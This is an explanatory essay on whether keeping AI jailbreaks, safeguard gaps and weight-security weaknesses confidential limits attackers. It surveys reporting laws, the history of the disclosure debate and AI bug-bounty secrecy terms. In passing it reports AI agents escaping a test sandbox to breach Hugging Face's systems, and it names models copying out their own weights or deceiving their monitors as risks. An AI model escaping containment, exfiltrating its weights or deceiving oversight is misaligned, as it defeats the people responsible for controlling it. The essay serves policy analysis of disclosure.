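# Does keeping AI jailbreaks and safeguard gaps secret reduce what attackers can do?

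## What is kept secret in AI safety reports, and from whom

Companies that build large AI models keep confidential records of how people have bypassed, or could bypass, the protections on those models. Outside testers write some of these records, and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to collect others. The records describe ways to make a model help with something its developer forbids, such as building a weapon, and weaknesses in the locks, networks and staffing that protect the model itself from theft. People in the field disagree about whether keeping them secret makes attackers less capable. Critics call it "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers' ignorance. Supporters say that withholding the specifics gives developers time to fix the problems.

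### How developers protect a model, and what theft undoes

Most people use the strongest models as hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back. Hosting lets the developer place safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse, at several points between request and answer.

One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself on dangerous requests until it reliably declines them. The developer can also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. In monitoring, staff and automated tools search past use for signs of abuse, and the developer can close an account. Access limits restrict who may use the model or its riskier functions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of an EU code of practice that covers the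 most advanced models, lists measures of all these kinds and calls for developers to make them robust against deliberate attack.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one question or a narrow topic, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which matters to someone who needs help throughout a long project. The broader term safeguard gap covers any known weakness in a safeguard, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The developer of a hosted model can respond by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier, and the fix reaches all users at once. The patch window is the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working fix.

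All of this depends on users reaching the model through the developer's servers. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it answers a request. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, with no classifier unless they install one. The developer then has no logs to read or account to close. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the holder can weaken or remove that by training the model further. The developer also can't apply later fixes to the copy.

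The same is true of an open-weight model, whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. Developers who sign the EU code therefore promise to protect a model's weights only until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

A weight-security gap is a weakness in the physical, computer or staff security that protects weights from theft. Under the European Commission's code, developers should plan for "non-state external threats" roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Developers must also plan for insiders, among whom the drafters include AI models that copy out their own weights.

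### What a report can hold, and who might read it

A tester who defeats the safeguards of a hosted model can report the result at three levels of detail. The tester can disclose only that a gap exists. The tester can also describe its general type and severity: which safeguard failed, for what sort of request, how reliably, and how much skill and time the work took. At the most detailed level, the tester gives instructions precise enough for a reader to repeat the attack. Security reviews of a company's buildings and networks produce a different kind of information, about where a particular site's protection of the model weights is weak.

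How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. An attacker who knows only that a jailbreak exists knows that it is worth searching for. Knowing its type and severity narrows the search. Instructions for reproducing it make the search unnecessary, and anyone with an account can then use the jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Details of the defences at a site that stores model weights help only people able and willing to break into that site. That is a far smaller group, but if they steal the weights, nobody can recall them. Arguments about "disclosure" tend to treat all this information alike, although a company can easily publish a jailbreak's severity and withhold the prompts.

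Details of a safeguard flaw can also be shared with some groups and kept from others. The developer needs the full detail because its engineers can hardly confirm a flaw or test a repair without reproducing it. The tester already has that detail, often under a non-disclosure agreement. A regulator needs enough to judge whether the company is controlling the risk, though how much is enough is debatable. Publishing the information makes it available to customers and independent researchers who could put it to good use, but also to attackers.

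Other developers have a practical interest in learning about safeguard gaps because their own models may have the same flaws. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As of late 2025, it was unclear how the companies used the agreement in practice, and the institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other firms.

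### What the reporting laws require and conceal

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following the code of practice, though they may choose another adequate method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

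| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 days for theft of weights |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
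| Required detail | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Harm, chain of events, response; later a root-cause analysis |
| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2029 | Summary of the developer's safety report, with removals |

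All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival cannot obtain them by request, according to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The largest developers must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt too, and officials must restrict reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". That restriction does not cover incident reports in general. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other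 state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

New York's legislators used much of California's wording. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, officials may also forward both incident reports and summaries about internal use to other government bodies, and the forwarded documents remain exempt from public-records requests. California's provision on forwarding does not mention the internal-use summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel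 between states.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published in redacted form, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Any unredacted copy the state receives is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as are the auditor's working papers.

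The three states also require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they secure unreleased weights, and a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Developers may redact what they must to protect cybersecurity or public safety. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A reader may therefore learn that a company has withheld something about its defences without learning what it withheld.

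European officials can expect far more detail. A developer that signs the EU code gives the AI Office a report on each model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The report describes every safeguard and its limitations, the security measures around the weights, and how these meet the developer's security goal. It also includes available reports from outside security reviewers, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements. After a serious incident, an American state asks for "a short and plain statement", but under the EU code the developer must provide a root-cause analysis that covers "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions" of its protections. That analysis can amount to instructions for a jailbreak. The final version is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

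Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires officials to keep the information they obtain confidential. They may request only the data strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. Developers can leave out of the public version of a report anything that would undermine their safeguards or security.

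### Gaps that nobody has to report

The American laws attach their reporting duty to a "critical safety incident", and all three define it identically. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which in these laws means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds;
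- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A universal jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody misuses meets none of these conditions, and neither does an unguarded route into the servers that hold the weights. Even a theft of the weights falls under the first part only once someone is hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU code must report it within five days, whether or not anyone has been.

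An incident from July 2026 shows how high the American bar for mandatory reporting is. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how AI agents escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models. Both companies disclosed the breach voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena conclude that a developer would arguably not have had to report it under any of the three laws. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. It is unclear whether the agents deceived anyone, and harder still to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They call for states to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. Their conclusion is a legal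 argument about a contestable clause, but the laws more clearly do not require developers to report a safeguard gap that nobody has exploited.

Each of the three laws forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knew of a serious universal jailbreak could violate these laws by publicly describing its safeguards as sound, but probably not by saying nothing specific.

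The EU code comes closer to requiring reports of unexploited gaps, though only indirectly. A developer must explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update its report when it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" that justification. The code's examples include near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A newly found universal jailbreak could well require an update. However, this depends largely on the developer's own judgement of what is material, and the update is due only within a "reasonable" time.

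The American rules may become stricter. The Governor of California (2026) announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. For now, developers and their testers hold most of the information that would interest an attacker, and the states' confidentiality rules protect documents with comparatively little detail.

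### What it means to reduce an attacker's capability

A secret can be alarming to read and still be worth little to an attacker who has other ways of getting the same result. The useful measure is therefore a difference:

capability gain = what an attacker can do with the information − what the same attacker could do without it

How much the instructions for a jailbreak help an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without them. Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a forbidden task gains almost nothing if they already have another jailbreak that works as well. If they would have found the same jailbreak unaided in a week, they gain a week. A person with no skill and no alternative could gain all the help the model can give. The comparison has to include everything else within the attacker's reach, such as open-weight models and ordinary published sources.

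Some rules already take into account what is publicly available. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model gives if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The EU code does not require developers to secure the weights of a model that is less capable than one already free to download.

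Secrecy reduces what attackers can do only if they would have done more over time had the information been public. The comparison has to cover more than the first few days because publication also changes what defenders do. If publishing a jailbreak pushes a developer to make a repair it would otherwise have put off, attackers gain for a few days and then lose a method they might have used quietly for months.

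## The case that secrecy does little to stop attackers

The argument against hiding flaws is older than computers. In London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two locks that were thought to be unpickable. The first, a Chubb, took him about half an hour. The second had stood for decades in the shop window of its maker, Bramah, beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs worked on it for 51 hours over 16 days, as Churchill recounts in *The spectacle of security* (2015).

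The feat started a public argument over whether to discuss the weaknesses of locks openly. Hobbs and Dodd dismissed the fear that this would help thieves, who "know already much more than we can teach them", in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. They argued that owners lacked this knowledge and needed it, because dishonest people would be the first to use it. They compared discussing locks' weaknesses to newspaper exposés of adulterated milk, which taught customers to check what they bought but told milkmen nothing new. They also expected criticism to lead inventors to make better locks.

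Hobbs sold locks and gained from the publicity. Price, a rival manufacturer, complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". An encyclopaedia had explained the method almost twenty years earlier, but by Price's account very few people knew that, so a flaw can be in print for years and still be obscure. Churchill finds that lock-picking contests improved lock design less than firms and observers had hoped. One journalist of the time thought housebreakers took little interest in the controversy, since a crowbar opened an expensive lock as easily as a cheap one. If that was right, burglars gained little from the publicity because they already had another way in.

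### From ciphers to software

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) translates the second as requiring a system that does not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". All the security must lie in the key, the secret setting that sender and receiver choose. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the underlying assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

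*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different places and change them, so the loss of one does limited damage. A designer can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, which nobody can do for a design.

Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short draft for the body that sets internet standards, that hiding a software or hardware vulnerability makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They wrote that "information is currency" among some hackers, who gain status by revealing flaws, so the knowledge spreads quickly. Security professionals who keep quiet, they argued, deprive other defenders of the chance to find a solution. Their example was a weakness in the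 internet's domain name system, where they thought secrecy had probably delayed cryptographic protection. The draft offers only this one case and no data. Bellovin and Bush also endorsed giving manufacturers "a short but reasonable early warning" before publication.

Supporters of full disclosure went further. They wanted every detail of a flaw published immediately, and they gathered on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Scott Culp, a Microsoft security manager, called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001, as Smith noted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier became its best-known defender. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he argued that the case for secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that hackers can't discover flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about.

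Schneier argues that a software flaw hurts users far more than the company that sold the software, so the company treats it mainly as a public-relations problem. By his account, companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical" and still did nothing. They fixed flaws only when researchers published the full details. Schneier accepted the later compromise, in which researchers give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but he thought it works only while publication remains a credible threat. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had already corrected an earlier Schneier post on this point, arguing that the threat of disclosure is what makes companies act.

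Some first-hand experience supports Schneier. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson reported that companies often kept quiet about bugs until something like television coverage forced them to respond. Even a deadline did not always help. He described one company that spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame.

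But in a 2001 reply to Culp on the mailing list Information Security News, one supporter of full disclosure acknowledged that hackers used published flaws to write attack programs, which "greatly decrease Internet security". Gene Spafford, a computer scientist who had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", wrote on Bugtraq in 1994 that he had yet to see evidence that full disclosure brought good fixes sooner. From what company staff had told him, it sometimes made companies release fixes with less testing.

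### Carrying the lesson over to AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI from this history in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that the idea of protecting a system by hiding how it works is "in a technical sense correct", since attackers must first work out what they are attacking. But they object to relying on it, because it can give a company a false sense of security. They also argue from decades of experience that closed development tends to produce weaker systems. In the full version of the paper, they add that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, "not the specific attack found". Hiding one attack leaves the flaw in place for somebody else to find.

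They illustrate the value of published attacks with the history of anonymised data. Organisations released supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, although experts had voiced doubts about the techniques. Practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data, and by then nobody could take the records back.

Hall and colleagues want AI developers to state precisely which threats a system does not protect against. They also want a clear process for reporting flaws and protection for the people who report them. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing that would reveal flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact their findings. Hall and colleagues favour graded disclosure, in which the public eventually learns of a flaw, rather than publishing jailbreaks as soon as they are discovered.

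The paper also describes where the comparison with computer security is weaker. If a developer publishes the metrics it uses to build a model's guardrails, the guardrails may become easier to game, and the paper finds no good parallel for this in security research. It also cites Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI, because vulnerabilities in both fields are hard to fix. The difficulty of fixing them is a serious problem for the case against secrecy, which depends heavily on publication leading to fixes.

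### The argument applied to jailbreaks

Put together and applied to jailbreaks, these claims make the following argument:

1. Attackers find jailbreaks without any help from confidential reports.
2. People who find jailbreaks share them openly, so attackers who can't find one can copy one.
3. Attackers who use an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards and need no jailbreak.
4. Keeping a report confidential therefore takes little away from attackers.
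5. Developers repair flaws sooner when outsiders know about them, or soon will.
6. Defenders, customers and voters can't respond to a weakness they have never heard of.
7. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps those people ignorant, and it may even help attackers by delaying repairs.

Secrecy harms the public even if no one exploits the flaw. A business choosing between two models can't compare their safeguards if the testers who broke them have signed non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy also keeps voters from knowing whether a safety law is working. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, warned that secrecy usually "contributes to a false feeling of security". That feeling could lead a customer to trust a model with work it should not do.

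However, customers and voters need to know how serious the weakness is and whether the developer has dealt with it, and they rarely need the attack instructions for that. Schneier's account of companies dismissing flaws as "theoretical" suggests why critics distrust an announcement that leaves out the details, but a company would find it harder to dismiss a finding that a regulator or an independent tester had reproduced.

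### What Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open

Kerckhoffs told designers what to assume about the enemy, but his principle doesn't cover what to do about a flaw in a system that people are already using. Schneier's *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002) separates the principle, which requires security that does not depend on secrecy, from the decision whether to publish. Bellovin later made a similar remark, reproduced on a reference page titled *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret".

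A safeguard that works only until someone thinks of the right prompt fails Kerckhoffs's test, whether or not anyone publishes the prompt. The prompt is in effect a key that the developer did not choose and may not know exists. There may be many such keys, and the developer can't replace them as easily as the key to a cipher. This is a good reason to build safeguards that stay effective when attackers know how they work, but it does not by itself justify publishing a working jailbreak while the developer is still repairing the model.

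Schneier says publication is useful when two conditions are met: people are able and willing to evaluate the system, and others on the same side can learn from its mistakes. Missile guidance fails the second condition, so Schneier would keep it classified. Jailbreaks meet both conditions to some extent, since outside researchers study them and rival developers may have the same flaws. The locks and network defences at one company's data centre look more like missile guidance, because few outsiders could check them and the details would help thieves most.

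In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, Spafford argues that secrecy provides some real security by making attackers do more work. He says it fails when owners treat it as their primary protection or try to suppress knowledge of a flaw indefinitely.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Anderson's 2002 paper also shows mathematically that, in an ideal world, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He later restated this result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

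Suppose a system has many bugs, each with its own rate of discovery. If bug *i* has rate *Eᵢ*, the chance that it survives *t* random tests is e^(−*Eᵢt*). Testers fix every bug they find. The common bugs go early and the rare ones remain, and over a wide range of *t* the chance that the next test hits a remaining bug is approximately

*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing makes a failure ten times rarer.

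Suppose the owner hides the design, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested the system before it was closed, only attackers face the extra difficulty, and their chance of success on each attempt drops to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders had to do their testing on the closed system, their *t* tests were only as effective as *t*/λ tests of an open one. The extra bugs they missed multiply the failure rate by λ, the attackers' extra difficulty divides it by λ, and the result is *K*/*t*, the same as for the open system.

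The result concerns how hard flaws are to find over the long run. Publishing one known, unrepaired jailbreak is different because attackers no longer have to search for it, while the developer still needs time to respond. Anderson lists such temporary effects among the things that upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

The proof also assumes that the bugs are numerous and independent, that people discover them at random, and that someone fixes each bug immediately without introducing new ones. AI models don't meet all of these conditions. Developers can be slow to repair a safeguard, and nobody can repair a stolen copy of the weights. New models and further training can introduce new flaws. Attackers also search where they expect to succeed rather than at random.

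Jailbreaks are unlikely to be independent of one another, since finding one may help people find others like it. Anderson describes how this happened with the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was fairly obscure for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors became largely ineffective. Related flaws can sometimes help defenders too, because engineers can build one defence against a whole family of attacks.

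The developer of a hosted model can examine its weights and logs, but attackers and independent testers usually can't, so secrecy about the design slows them without affecting the developer's own staff. Anderson replies that, for ordinary software, tens of thousands of outside testers soon find more bugs than a few dozen insiders, even if bugs are 100 times harder to find from outside. Whether that is true of AI depends on how many outsiders test models seriously and report what they find.

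Another of Anderson's calculations supports part of the case against secrecy and weakens another part. It assumes a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them, while a defender who spends a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding that same bug first. If jailbreaks are this plentiful, hiding one achieves little because attackers will soon find another, but repairing one also achieves little, so publishing jailbreaks to force repairs does less good. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's worry that disclosure could then do net harm, since patched software becomes barely safer and unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. Hosted models largely avoid the problem of unpatched software because a fix reaches every user at once.

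### Which premises are empirical

Most of the argument against secrecy about jailbreaks depends on how readily attackers find jailbreaks, how widely they share them, whether open-weight models are good enough for what attackers want to do, and whether publicity speeds up sound repairs. These are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between a trick that works on one question and a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find. That people can't act on what they don't know is close to a truism, but how much detail they need is also an empirical question. How much the public's interest in knowing should count against a risk of misuse is a value judgement.

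The claim that attackers find jailbreaks unaided is also incomplete without an estimate of how long they take. Suppose attackers would discover a jailbreak after six months and the developer can repair it in two weeks. Keeping it secret for those two weeks would prevent attackers from ever using it, even though they would otherwise have found it without help.

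## The case for withholding the details, for a time or for good

Supporters of secrecy can accept that skilled attackers will find many jailbreaks on their own. They argue that attackers differ greatly in skill and that repairs take time. Publishing a jailbreak before developers fix it lets less skilled attackers use it without having to find it themselves.

People who accept this reasoning disagree about how long to keep the details secret. Some would withhold details of the most dangerous jailbreaks indefinitely, as OpenAI and Anthropic require of the outsiders they pay to look for such jailbreaks. Others favour an embargo, an agreed period in which only those who can fix a flaw know about it, followed by some form of publication.

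### Whom a disclosure helps

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, tried to explain why soldiers and programmers hold opposite beliefs about secrecy. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it works much less well if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another where it is. Attackers can do all of this with most software, because they can probe a program thousands of times with almost no effort or expense and post what they learn online.

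By this test, a hosted model resembles software more than the pit. Anyone with an account can try again after a refusal and share a prompt that works, so secrecy about the safeguards should wear away. But Swire noted that a defender can make each attack resemble a first attack by filling in old pits and digging new ones unpredictably. A developer does something similar when it retrains a classifier. He also thought hidden surveillance survives repeated attacks better than traps do, because an intruder who never notices a camera learns little about it. Similarly, a user sees a refusal but may not know that staff are reviewing the account.

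Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, classified disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* pointed out that the model ranks these effects only as high or low, without numbers. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to put defences in place. A company that sells packaged software may need millions of customers to install a patch, and it can hardly tell all of them about the flaw without attackers hearing too.

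The developer of a hosted model can repair a flaw for everyone, and a tester can report the flaw to the developer privately. Publishing an unrepaired jailbreak therefore helps attackers but does little for defenders, which fits Swire's military category. If other companies' models have the same flaw, publishing it also helps those companies defend against it, which fits his information-sharing category. Publishing the prompt should help attackers much less after the repair, so some people would withhold the details only until then. Others would never publish them because they believe some jailbreaks remain too useful to attackers even after the repair.

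AI developers had an early version of this argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text-generating model GPT-2 and called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that withholding it was futile. One of them complained that the delay was several months, when software researchers often wait only about one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that people on both sides were relying too much on ideas from computer security. They set out factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

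How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they already have the knowledge, or would soon get it by themselves or from one another, and whether they could use it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same factors, and also on how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". The size of this group depends on what the researcher publishes. If only a handful of experts could have made the discovery, even quite skilled attackers benefit from reading about it. If the publication includes a ready-made tool, unskilled attackers benefit as well. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find could help both skilled and unskilled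 attackers, but it gives them only the model's answers. Making a pathogen from those answers takes laboratory skill, whereas sending a fraudulent email takes almost none.

Critics of secrecy often point out that the most capable attackers, such as states, don't need a published jailbreak. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that all wrongdoers matter, including the many with less talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and suggest researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a sensible way to choose a norm, because nothing would stay secret if everyone published on the assumption that others would. It is less useful for predicting what withholding one report will achieve, because withholding it won't keep the jailbreak from attackers if they are already sharing it.

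Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They were writing about AI research in general, whereas a jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw because the developer can usually change the model or its classifiers. But the developer can't fix weaknesses elsewhere that the model's answers could help an attacker exploit.

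### Permanent secrecy for weapons topics

This last point matters most for biological and chemical weapons. If a jailbroken model finds a dangerous software flaw, somebody can usually patch it. But Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that there is still no vaccine for HIV. On nuclear weapons, they point out that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Where defences are this weak, publication mainly helps attackers, and the scale of the possible harm makes that help more dangerous.

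Repairing a model doesn't always make a jailbreak safe to publish. The repair may block one prompt but leave the underlying flaw, and the old prompt then points attackers to that flaw. The prompt may also still work on another company's model. And a tester who reports a jailbreak has to show that it worked, usually by including the model's answers. If those answers contain real help with making a nerve agent, they remain dangerous even if the developer fully repairs the model.

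OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks on weapons topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI selects the participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

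In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. It wanted jailbreaks that people could misuse on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, quote terms that forbid participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers.

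Under both programmes, a finder can't publish anything without the company's consent, even after the flaw is fixed, and this obligation has no end date. The company can still publish. Anthropic has published several jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about them.

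The argument from biology justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, and perhaps the technique. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a universal jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the developer took to fix it. The agreements cover all of these.

### The objection to indefinite agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a serious risk, because attackers could use a jailbreak that a researcher published before the developer fixed it. But they think the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, and a successful universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

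The suspicion is reasonable even without evidence of bad faith. Swire (2006) argued in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on two largely separate assessments, one about security and one about competition. A company can therefore profit from a secret that protects nobody. For example, the bounty platform HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow a company to disable disclosure for its programme. Finders then need the company's permission to publish any report, including one it has marked "Not Applicable". If the company is right that the report describes no flaw, keeping it secret has no security value.

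The finder may also be unable to warn other developers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that an attack on one AI system will likely succeed on another, so a single flaw may concern a dozen or more organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak to one company's bounty may report it to another company. US congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to a similar restriction on organisations using an Anthropic model to find software flaws, arguing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

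Developers can reply that they warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which its six member companies signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Progress Update* states that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and that some of the resources the Forum plans to share are too sensitive to publish. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

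The Forum also says its members want confidentiality because companies share less if they fear that what they reveal will bring regulatory penalties, help competitors or expose them to lawsuits. It warns lawmakers against rules under which taking part in such an exchange triggers a duty to report, since companies would then limit what they share.

This is a good argument for letting developers talk in private, but it isn't a reason for an outsider who finds a flaw to stay silent once it is fixed. The Forum's agreement also leaves out SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which is not a member, although the Forum plans to bring in other developers. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that receives a jailbreak decides whether to tell its rivals.

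Joining a bounty is voluntary, as a developer might point out, but people who decline often have nowhere else to report a jailbreak. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists jailbreaks among the problems that AI companies seldom accept in their disclosure programmes, at 27%. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's stated reason is that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They add that many people who find jailbreaks avoid the agreements and post their findings on X. If so, strict secrecy terms may cause some of the uncontrolled publication they are meant to prevent.

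### Embargoes, from software to AI

Computer security has a long-established alternative called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and the public later. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. If it accepts a report of a flaw, it contacts the software's maker. It can help the maker develop and test a patch and warn other firms whose products contain the same code. It then publishes a note about the flaw. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn those other firms itself and publishes anyway.

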